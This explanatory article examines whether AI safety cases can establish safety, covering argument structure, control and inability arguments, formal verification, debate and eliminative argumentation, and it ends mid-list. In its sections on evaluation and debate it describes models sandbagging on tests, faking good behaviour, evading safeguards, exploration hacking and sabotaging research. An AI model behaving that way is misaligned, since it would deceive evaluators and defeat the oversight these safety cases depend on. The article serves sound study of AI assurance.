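# Can a safety case establish that an AI model is safe, or only survive attempts to refute it?

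## What a safety case is, and what it would mean to establish safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British law has long required the operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways to produce one, and since 2024 AI companies and government institutes have been adapting the practice to powerful AI models. People disagree about whether a good safety case can give positive grounds for believing that a model is safe, or can only show that nobody who looked for a fault has found one so far. The second would be weaker support for letting millions of people use the model.

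Writers on AI usually take their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-56, 2007). Under the standard, a contractor must supply "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for treating the system as "safe for a given application in a given environment". A safety case therefore covers only the application and environment it was written for. A case for a lift that carries office workers no longer applies when somebody starts moving machinery in it, and a case for a model that answers customers' billing questions does not cover the same model when it writes software.

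"Safe" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The ministry counts a system as safe when someone has demonstrated that its risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A safe system can therefore still hurt people, and a harmless vehicle does not count as safe if nobody has demonstrated that its risk meets this standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts the same burden of proof on AI developers, saying that reviewers should presume a system unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

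### Claim, argument and evidence

In the lift example, the owner's top claim, the statement the whole case is meant to support, might be that the lift will not fall while carrying up to eight people in this building. The evidence might be a load test on the cables, a drop test of the emergency brake and a log of monthly inspections.

None of this evidence supports the claim by itself. A certificate that the cables held two tonnes records only how those cables performed on one day. The argument connects the evidence to the claim: a full car weighs much less than two tonnes; if the cables break anyway, the brake grips the rails, as it did in the drop test; and inspections catch wear in the cables or the brake before it becomes dangerous. A fall would then require both the cables and the brake to fail between two inspections. Each of these steps is a smaller claim with its own evidence, so a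 full case branches downwards like a tree.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. If the drop test used a new brake and the brake in service is fifteen years old, the difference is a defeater, and the owner has to answer it or knowingly accept the risk.

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, criticize a published AI safety case template for this omission. In the template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two.

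For an AI model, Buhl and colleagues sketched a case for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account, and divided it into four parts:

- **Scope:** the model as trained, with an AI assistant watching for misuse, plus an allowance for a year of improvement in how people prompt and equip the model. Once the model outgrows the allowance, the developer has to write a new case.
- **Objective:** a probability below one in ten million a year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
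- **Argument:** the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause such harm, even if it or its user tried. Specialists call this an inability argument.
- **Evidence:** results of capability tests, reports from outside testers, and expert judgement about which capabilities would be dangerous.

They offered the sketch as an illustration and did not vouch for its soundness.

### From reactors and oil platforms to AI

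Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, explained the appeal of safety cases by comparing two responses to accidents. In 1862 a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery in Northumberland, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later the law required at least two outlets for every seam, a rule that addressed one known danger. After the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974 and the toxic release at Seveso in Italy in 1976, British regulations of 1984 instead required manufacturers to prepare a safety case showing that they had identified and controlled their major hazards. Cullen (1996) pointed out in *The Development of Safety Legislation* that large accidents often come from several factors coinciding and that history seldom repeats itself exactly, so a rule written in response to one disaster may not prevent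 the next.

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to British nuclear regulation in 1965. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men in 1988, regulations of 1992 required offshore installations to have a safety case that the regulator had formally accepted. By 2014, three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one standard graphical notation.

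Much of the benefit of a safety case may come from writing it. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), by an official responsible for offshore safety in Australia, describes a platform operator who discovered, while preparing the case, long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves. The operator spent about £6 million on changes. Such discoveries can make a safety case worth having even if its top claim remains open to doubt.

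Safety cases reached AI policy in 2024. In May, Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a plan for handling models with dangerous capabilities. One of its levels of protection was called "safety case with red team validation". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted the Ministry of Defence's definition and began a programme of "sketches", partial safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. It did not think anyone could yet write a full case for such models. Buhl and colleagues published their proposal in October. The following February, Google DeepMind (2025) described a safety case as "an assessable argument" that the developer had reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

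### Three meanings of "establish"

Someone who asks a developer to establish that a model is safe may want proof that harm cannot occur. Wilkinson thought that a society could probably have absolute safety only by giving up hazardous activities. Narrower properties can be proved. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which introduced a method for writing and checking safety cases, gives the example of a claim that a program has no deadlocks, where parts of the program wait for one another forever. "Severe harm" is much harder to define, since it depends on what people do with a model's answers. AISI noted in 2024 that most leading developers did not use formal proofs of safety and that it was unclear whether the technique would scale to their models.

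A developer can instead make the weaker claim of justified confidence that the risk is below some bound. This requires two numbers, the bound and the level of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is 95% confidence that a system's reliability is better than "three nines", or 999 successes in 1,000. The 95% reflects how much somebody knows about the system, so further testing can raise it without making the system more reliable. The calculation is routine for one component with a long test record, but it is much less clear how to get a confidence figure for a whole case, where dozens of claims rest on expert judgement. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can get a reliable absolute probability for a case. They still calculated figures, in the hope that these would at least help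 to compare one case with another.

In the least demanding sense, a safety case establishes safety if its claim has withstood every objection raised so far. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to express confidence as the number of resolved doubts out of the number listed, so that a case with eight of its ten doubts answered scores 8|10. Answering a ninth raises confidence, but nobody has defined by how much. The score also depends on who lists the doubts, since a team that thought of only three and answered them all would get a perfect score.

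Feakins and colleagues think that much work on AI safety cases has settled for this last meaning. They complain that developers present a system as safe because they could find nothing wrong with it at the time of deployment. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the case. The comparison is fair, but AI developers are worse placed to meet the standard. An aircraft engineer can explain why a wing holds, whereas Buhl and colleagues concede that even the developers of AI models lack that kind of understanding of their systems.

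People disagree about whether the last two meanings are separate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the Assurance 2.0 method, which aims at "indefeasible confidence", meaning a justification so complete that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Whoever writes the safety case builds the positive argument, searches for reasons to doubt it, and then accounts for the remaining risk. On this view, a thorough search for objections is one way to earn justified confidence. A sceptic will answer that a search finds only the objections somebody thought of, and that for a new technology the list is likely to be short.

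### Why one event can refute a safety claim and no record can verify it

The claim "this model will not cause severe harm in this use" covers every conversation the model will have in service, including future ones. A single conversation that leads to severe harm would refute the claim, but even a million harmless ones would not establish it, because the next could still cause harm. Observers could verify the claim only by watching every conversation it covers, and they would finish after the deployment had ended, long after the decision to release the model. Testing in advance does not solve this problem. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a system with open-ended uses. The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on the same asymmetry between refuting a general claim and verifying it.

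British courts once applied it to hoists, which are much like lifts. The Factories Act 1937 required every hoist to be "properly maintained". Cullen recounts that in 1949 the House of Lords held that a hoist's failure was enough to prove a breach, even if nobody could have foreseen the failure or explained it afterwards, and the employer had taken every reasonable step.

Refutation is less clear-cut outside a courtroom. A developer can respond to a reported harm by arguing that it was not severe, that the user went beyond the stated use, or that it would have happened without the model. The Ministry of Defence allows for such disputes. When data from service seem to refute an accepted safety case, the contractor must first carry out an analysis "to determine the true situation", and must then act to restore safety if the refutation stands.

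A claim about probability is different, because evidence can make it unreasonable to believe without logically contradicting it. Suppose the owner of 10,000 identical lifts claims that each has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in any year. One fall in a year would not be a reason to reject the claim, since a risk just under that limit would produce about one a year across all the lifts. But if the claim is true and the lifts fail independently, the chance of ten or more falls in a year is at most about 1 in 9 million, so after ten falls nobody should go on believing it.

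A clean record is now evidence too, though often weak evidence. Suppose one lift runs for ten years without falling. If its true risk of falling were 1 in 10 a year, it would do this about 35% of the time, so the record gives some reason to reject a risk that high. The figure is 99.0% for a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and 99.9% for 1 in 10,000, so the record barely helps to distinguish those two risks, and the owner's claim depends on which is correct.

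An AI developer may have records of a billion conversations, but they all come from a single model. Any flaw in that model is present in every copy, so the developer cannot assume that the copies fail independently, as the owner of many lifts can. No developer will observe a model for long enough to measure directly a risk of one in ten million a year, so the safety case needs argument to support what the record can't show.

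### Attacking a model and attacking the argument about it

A red team is a group of people or AI systems whose task is to make a system, a safeguard or an argument fail. In the 2024 framework's procedure, which Google calls "safety case with red team validation", the developer uses a safety case to set a target for how robust the safeguards must be, a red team tests the safeguards, and the developer releases the model only when they have met the target. Nobody has the job of attacking the safety case's reasoning behind the target. If the target is too low, the safeguards can pass and the release can still be dangerous.

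Attacking the argument means looking for hazards the case omits, tests that are irrelevant to the claim, and conclusions that do not follow. AISI planned this kind of red-teaming for the sketches.

The two attacks produce different results. Suppose that a company claims its customer-service model will never disclose one customer's bank details to another. A red team that gets the model to disclose them has shown that the claim is false. A reviewer might notice that the company ran all its tests in English, while a third of its customers write in Spanish. The claim may still be true, but the case no longer supports it. Because the burden of proof lies with the company, that is reason enough to hold the release until someone has run the missing tests.

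AISI counts a red team's failure to break a safeguard as evidence of safety only where there is reason to trust the search, for instance because the team was capable and had a strong incentive to succeed. An unskilled team with little time could fail to break even a weak safeguard. A developer who relies on survived attacks therefore also needs a positive argument, supported by evidence, that the attackers' search can be trusted.

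## How a safety argument leads from evidence to its top claim

A safety argument gets from test results to a statement such as "this model is safe to release" in many small steps. Each step has premises, a conclusion, and what philosophers call a warrant, the reason the premises are enough to support the conclusion. According to the summary of the international standard ISO/IEC 15026 in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), confidence in a conclusion depends on both confidence in the premises and the validity of the step. A reviewer can therefore accept every premise and still reject the conclusion.

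Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from software testing in *Assurance 2.0*. A developer claims that its testing was sound and offers three subclaims: the oracle, which decides whether a test result is correct, is reliable; the testers followed a sound procedure; and the software they tested is the software in service. The warrant is that nothing else could have made the testing unsound.

At the bottom of the tree, somebody has to judge whether an observation supports a claim. Suppose the oracle's reliability rests on its good record with the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed since then, an oracle that is unreliable today could have the same record. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how much likelier the evidence *e* is if the claim *c* is true than if it is false. One measure they discuss is:

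(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

The measure is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot hack, and the model fails a hacking test. A model without the skill would fail 95% of the time. If a skilled model would fail only 5% of the time, the measure is 0.9. If the testers prompted so badly that even a skilled model would fail 60% of the time, the measure drops to 0.23. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating such figures, but they think asking the question informally already exposes weak evidence.

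### Deductive and inductive steps

An engineer lists twelve ways a lift could hurt someone and shows that each is under control. Concluding from this that the lift is safe is an inductive step. The premises make the conclusion likely, but it could still be false because the engineer may have missed a hazard. In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The engineer can make this step deductive by adding a side claim, an extra premise that the twelve hazards are the only ones and that controlling each separately controls them all together.

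The second half of that side claim is easy to overlook. If a company accepts five separate risks from a model, each just below its limit for the whole model, the total could be nearly five times that limit.

*Assurance 2.0* recommends that every step above the evidence should eventually be deductive. In an inductive step, the doubt lies in an unstated gap between the premises and the conclusion, so nobody has the job of looking for evidence about it. Once the engineer writes "these are all the hazards" into the case, a reviewer can ask how the engineer knows. The remaining doubts then concern either the evidence or an assumption that everybody can see. While a case is incomplete, Bloomfield and Rushby would let its writer fill a gap with a side claim that amounts to "something missing here", without evidence, as a reminder. They also think a case needs deductive steps to be indefeasible,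 and these steps make it simpler to combine confidence in the subclaims.

A writer can make any weak step deductive by adding the premise "if the subclaims are true, the conclusion is true", but this adds no information about the system. Making the step deductive helps only if there is good evidence for the added premise. Engineers have such evidence for lifts because they can learn from more than a century of accidents. For a general-purpose AI model, however, the claim that a list of dangers is complete may be the most doubtful one in the case. Bloomfield and Rushby accept inductive steps where there is no alternative, provided that the writer acknowledges the gap. They treat even a fully deductive case as an approximation to a proof, because its premises, and therefore its conclusion, are plausible rather than certain.

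### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments for AI models into four kinds and illustrates them with a diamond that someone might steal. One could argue that the diamond is safe because that person is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

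An inability argument has to hold even if somebody removes every safeguard. A red team first works out how users, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks that are safe to run and that any model capable of causing the catastrophe should pass. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). The developer must also argue that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if it existed, that the model will not acquire the ability after release, and that the red team is about as good at devising attacks as the people it stands in for. The argument is stronger if the model fails even much easier versions of the tasks, because a small improvement in prompting is then unlikely to let it pass the hard versions.

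Clymer and colleagues rate this argument as strong but short-lived. They expect that a system able to automate half of the economy's cognitive work would also have some of the dangerous capabilities.

A control argument accepts that a model may be capable of causing harm and relies on safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with a weapon, or a second model that monitors the first. The developer assumes that some users, and perhaps the model, are trying as hard as they can to get round the safeguards, and has a red team try to do so too. The red team has advantages over a real attacker because it knows how the safeguards work and can practise against them. But the argument fails if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the thief can run the model without the safeguards. The argument also weakens as models get better at planning,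 since a model might find a way round the safeguards that no red team thought of.

A developer who makes a trustworthiness argument claims that the model will behave well even when it could do serious harm. The evidence is good behaviour in a wide range of tests, but it is hard to show that this will continue in use. Users may try harder to misuse the model than the testers did. Some inputs that cause terrible behaviour may also be too rare to turn up in testing. If one conversation in ten million contains such an input, a test of 100,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would receive about ten that contain one. The model could also be faking good behaviour until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

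A deference argument relies on an AI adviser's judgement about another system's safety, so somebody must first show that the adviser is trustworthy.

### A cyber inability argument, step by step

The most detailed inability argument comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It is a template for arguing that a model does not give attackers dangerous help with hacking. They chose a qualitative top claim, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they thought a numerical limit would suggest more precision than the evidence allowed. The argument runs as follows, with the places where it could fail:

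1. The model's overall risk is acceptable if its risk is acceptable in each area, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. This fails if the developer has missed an area, or if several acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one.
2. Cyber risk is acceptable if the risks from conventional attacks and from novel ones both are. Every attack is one or the other, so the step is deductive. But the developer cannot test a model on attacks that nobody has imagined, and has to rely on monitoring after release, with a plan for taking the model offline. Harm could come faster than the monitoring detects it, and developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If the weights are public, they can't withdraw it at all.
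3. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In the worked example, somebody with technical skills but no expertise in hacking uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest combinations, on the theory that a model that is no help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This fails if a model finds different things hard than people do, or if the developer does not know about an attack method because governments keep it secret.
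4. Proxy tasks stand in for the real attack. They are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The claim is that a model scoring below a set threshold could not raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The exercises may be unlike real infrastructure, or the threshold may be too high. To set it, the developer needs to know how people at each level score without the model, and volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals. A developer in a hurry to release may also choose exercises that its model does badly on.
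5. The developer has to choose how to run the exercises. A person chatting with the model might fail where an automated agent built from the same model succeeds, so testing only one arrangement could miss the dangerous one.
6. A low score is evidence of inability only if the testers got the model's best performance out of it. They try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it on solved exercises. A hostile state may have better training examples than the testers do. The model might also be sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately underperforms.

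Goemans and colleagues leave three of the template's side claims without evidence. One of these, that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, is true by definition. The other two are that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every important cause of misleadingly low scores. Both could easily be false, so they work like Bloomfield and Rushby's "something missing here". Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

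For the strongest models, the conclusion itself has since become hard to defend. Anthropic had its models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. A developer could still use the template for a weaker model, but would have to argue from safeguards or trustworthiness for one like Mythos Preview.

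### What a formal proof covers and what it assumes

Several of the template's weak points arise because a test only samples what a system can do. A formal proof covers every case within its scope. Each step follows fixed rules of logic, so a small program called a proof checker can verify the whole proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI that wrote the proof hallucinated, because the checker will reject any invalid proof.

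The largest demonstration so far is a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The project covered 123 open-source software libraries that Google already tested by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements and proved them, writing about 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of fuzzing had missed it.

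These proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. For those inputs the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") adds that the programs run one task at a time, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. A library could satisfy its proof and still compute wrong answers, and the program might crash if a real processor behaves differently from the model.

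Every such proof has assumptions of this sort. The Ethereum Foundation listed the assumptions behind a proof about SP1, a system for checking that a program ran correctly without running it again. The proof depends on the core of the proof checker, the software that extracted the design into a form the checker could read, and the translation of the official processor specification. It also assumes that memory behaves consistently and that certain lookup tables are correct. In a safety case, these assumptions would be side claims, which need evidence from outside the proof.

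Somebody also has to check that the statement proved is the right one. When Anthropic had AI agents formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program compared the statement they had proved with the one in a standard mathematical library. That was feasible because the theorem fits in one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Nobody has a comparable statement of "this model is safe" to check a proof against.

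Another Anthropic experiment suggests how much depends on the statement being proved. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. Claude found eight of the bugs when it had to work out what rule the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions.

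A proof can be useful in a safety case as one premise among many. *Resolute* (2014) introduced a language for writing such cases. It includes a rule that if a program runs on seL4, an operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, then other programs can't alter its memory. The step is deductive, and an engineer only has to check which system is installed.

Bloomfield and Rushby's testing example included the subclaim that the tested software is the software in service. For an AI model, an outside evaluator normally has to take the developer's word for this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. FlashProve worked on a model with 400 billion parameters, but took about 72 times the usual computation.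 Its developers do not promise that their paper, their formal protocol and the code that runs all match. Even a perfect proof of which model wrote a reply would not show whether the reply is dangerous.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 to make proof central to the case. They aim for AI with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", a phrase quoted by Goemans and colleagues. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may put an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

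The main objection is that the world model for a public chatbot would have to include what a terrorist could do with its answers, and nobody has equations for that. Anthropic and Theorem only had to model a processor and an operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify a small operating system kernel. They needed a model of the computer that included interrupts and power failures, but a computer has a published design. If a chatbot's world model leaves out a route to harm, the chatbot will still be dangerous even though the proof is valid. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that even with ordinary software, designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it.

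A defender can reply that the world model does not have to predict events exactly. For an AI that controls the valves in a chemical plant, cautious upper limits on pressure and temperature would be enough, and engineers already know how to calculate those. This seems right, and suggests the approach is promising for narrow uses in well-understood settings. It offers much less for the open-ended assistants that most AI safety cases are about.

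### A safety argument based on debate

Theory might also help by showing that a training method produces honest models. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out such an argument for AISI in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI company using a slightly superhuman model for its own research. The model works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back the equivalent of a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results that humans cannot easily check.

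To prevent this, the company trains the model through debates between two copies. One copy, the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. They follow a single line of disagreement down to a question simple enough for a human, or a simulation of one, to judge. If the rules are right, both copies do best by being honest. The safety case then needs four claims:

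| Claim | What theory could supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | A proof that good enough strategies exist within realistic limits on computing | Whether training finds them |
| A model that plays this well is wrong in only a small fraction of cases | A proof that short debates give nearly the same answers as exhaustive ones | Whether exhaustive debates lead to the truth |
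| The error rate stays low in use | Bounds on the harm from errors while training continues | Whether the company retrains often enough and updates every copy |
| So few errors cannot cause a catastrophe | A calculation of how many bad actions to expect in one run | How many bad actions sabotage would take |

The first claim has the largest gap. A model might avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training does not reinforce them, a behaviour called exploration hacking. The company would need evidence that the model is not doing this, and in 2025 Buhl, Pfau and colleagues did not know how to obtain it. They wrote that their reason for treating exploration hacking as the main obstacle was "mostly a hunch", and they left the space for evidence blank.

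For the second claim, they compare a real debate with an imaginary one in which humans judge every possible argument and counterargument. Nobody could run the imaginary debate, but a proof could show that the real one reaches almost the same answers. Earlier kinds of debate could fall short of this because a dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The prover-estimator rules are meant to make this a losing strategy. The proof would still have to assume stability, meaning that slightly different probabilities along the way would not change the final answer, and they had no evidence for that either. Failure would be less harmful in this case, since the method would return no answer to an unstable question.

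The fourth claim depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a run contains 2,000 actions, one in 1,000 is bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. A run will then contain two bad actions on average, and if errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 21,500. But a model with the same average could behave perfectly in 99 runs and take 200 bad actions in the hundredth. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for one run to coordinate with another. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues concede that copies of one model might still coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

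A proof cannot guarantee that human judges are reliable. Their random mistakes should cancel out during training, but if a certain kind of bad argument consistently persuades them, training will teach the model to use it. Trial debates can measure such consistent errors in mathematics, where answers are known, but much less well for a question such as which research project is most promising. Experiments had found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but the benefit had not carried over to cases without that advantage. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expected good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and concluded that the overall argument was not strong with the techniques of 2025.

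## Arguing for safety by removing reasons for doubt

The arguments so far build from evidence towards a claim of safety, and critics look for gaps afterwards. Some safety engineers instead start by listing every reason they can find to doubt the claim. They then try to remove the reasons one at a time, and consider the claim justified to the extent that they succeed. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set out this method in a 2015 report and called it eliminative argumentation.

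### Three kinds of doubt

The idea of a defeater comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who studied conclusions that a reasonable person may have to withdraw after learning more. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, gives the example of an object that looks red, which is normally a good reason to believe that it is red. Someone who learns that red lights are shining on it loses that reason, because a white object would look red too. But the lights are not evidence that the object is some other colour, since red objects also look red in red light. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater, because it undermines the connection between the reason and the conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false, such as a label marked "white" on the object.

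Pollock thought that every defeater was either rebutting or undercutting. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), add undermining defeaters, which are doubts about the evidence itself. Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the conclusion. If Tweety is a bat, the evidence is wrong, which undermines the argument. If Tweety is a chick of a species that flies, the evidence is correct but does not establish that Tweety can fly, which undercuts the argument.

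Suppose a model fails 200 test tasks, and its developer concludes that it cannot write working malware. Working malware from the model would rebut the claim. Finding that the results came from an older model would undermine the evidence. Finding that the testers never gave the model the software tools that hackers use would undercut the step from the evidence to the claim. Only the malware would show that the model is dangerous, but a developer who bears the burden of proof has to answer all three doubts.

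### A worked example

Goodenough and colleagues apply the method to the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. The evidence is a review in which experts found no ambiguities and logs of people using the keypad without errors. They then ask what could be wrong with each piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Reason for doubt | Kind | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
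| Expert review | The experts reviewed a design that is no longer current | Undermining | Yes |
| Expert review | The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Yes |
| User logs | The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Yes |
| User logs | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Undercutting | Yes |
| User logs | The people in the trials were unlike the real users | Undercutting | No |
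| User logs | The conditions were unlike those of real use | Undercutting | No |

The team has removed four of six doubts, so its score is 4|6. It removed the doubt about the review process, for instance, by pointing out that the reviewers followed accepted practice for judging such designs. Somebody could ask how good accepted practice is, and then question the answer. Goodenough and colleagues admit that doubts can go on forever in principle. In practice, a team stops when it thinks a further doubt would not be credible, and it marks where it stopped so that a reviewer can disagree.

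On this view, a successful test supports a safety claim only by removing reasons to doubt it. Ten thousand error-free entries by the engineers who designed the keypad would not reduce either of the remaining doubts.

### What the count does and does not mean

The score 4|6 is not a fraction, so it differs from 2|3, and it is not the probability that the claim is true. If a reviewer asks whether colour-blind nurses can read the keys, the score drops to 4|7, even though the keypad is no worse and the team now understands it better.

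Goodenough and colleagues took the notation from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who named it after Francis Bacon. Bacon had argued in 1620 that a theory gains support when it holds in varied circumstances, and that more instances of the same kind add little. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, a NASA report, explains Cohen's version with the biologist Karl von Frisch's experiments on bees. To find out whether bees can tell colours apart, von Frisch tested whether they would return to sugar on a blue card. They might have been following the card's smell or shape, so he varied those too. In Cohen's scheme, the researchers in a field rank such variables by how often they have overturned similar theories. The first test varies the top-ranked variable, the second varies the top two together, and so on. A theory that passes the first three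 of five tests scores 3|5, and repeating a test never raises the score. That theory has better support than one that passed only two of the same five, though nobody can say how much better.

Eliminative argumentation drops the ranking, which weakens the score considerably. Graydon imagines a claim about software that rests on a test report. One doubt is that the testers may have tested the wrong version, and the other is that random memory errors may have corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. A team gets 1|2 whether it has removed only the serious doubt about the version or only the absurd one about memory errors.

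We can put numbers on the difference with an example from the 2015 report. To claim with 99% statistical confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a team needs 4,603 random test runs without a failure. The report treats a possible failure in one batch of 4,100 runs as one doubt and a possible failure in the other 503 as a second. Counting just these two doubts, a team that has completed only one batch without a failure scores 1|2, whichever batch it was. But if the runs are independent, the team has 98.3% confidence in the claim after the large batch and about 40% after the small one.

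Goodenough and colleagues knew that doubts differ in importance. They replied that a sensible developer would leave trivial ones off the list, and advised readers to look at the doubts that remain and pay little attention to the total. This is good advice, but a reader who follows it learns nothing from the score that the list of open doubts doesn't already show. Graydon describes a later proposal by Duan and colleagues that instead treats 8|10 as more confidence than 4|5, because the team found and removed more doubts. That would reward a developer for padding the list with doubts that are easy to remove. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, warns about such "confidence-inflating" entries. Graydon found no published study showing that the benefits of the count outweigh its potential to mislead, and recommended giving it a different name from Cohen's.

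### Refuting "the system is unsafe"

Leaving the score aside, an eliminative argument has a simple logical form, where each *D* is one possible reason why the system is unsafe:

1. If the system is unsafe, at least one of *D*₁, *D*₂, … *D*ₙ is true.
2. None of *D*₁, *D*₂, … *D*ₙ is true.
3. Therefore the system is not unsafe.

The conclusion follows deductively from two premises. The first is that the list of doubts is complete, and the second is that the listed doubts have been removed. Work on the listed doubts can support only the second.

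*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses a simple example to show how a list of doubts can be incomplete. An electrician has installed a light and wants assurance that it works. The bulb, switch and wiring are all fine, and it's hard to think of anything else that could be wrong. Then somebody points out that the bulb could burn out next week. The list covered whether each part works now, but not how long it will last. The electrician has to rewrite the claim to say how long the light should last, and then find evidence about the lifetime of each part.

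A positive argument also has to assume that its list is complete. The engineer who showed that twelve lift hazards were under control had to assume that there was no thirteenth. Eliminative argumentation is therefore no better protected against an incomplete list than an ordinary safety case, but it may change how people search for problems. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to notice evidence that it is, and Bloomfield and colleagues think that arguing that it is unsafe can counteract this.

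### Three accounts of the same case

Assurance 2.0 treats the removal of doubts as one part of the work, alongside a positive argument and an assessment of residual doubts, the ones that the developer cannot remove and knowingly accepts. Doubts have a drastic effect under this method. Anybody working on the case can attach one to any claim, step or piece of evidence, even if it says only "I think there is something wrong here". The claim that it affects immediately becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim above it, up to the top. The team then investigates, with three possible results:

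- **The doubt is mistaken.** The team records why, and the claim regains its support. The record stays in the case for later readers who have the same worry.
- **The doubt is correct.** The team has to change the argument, and perhaps the system too.
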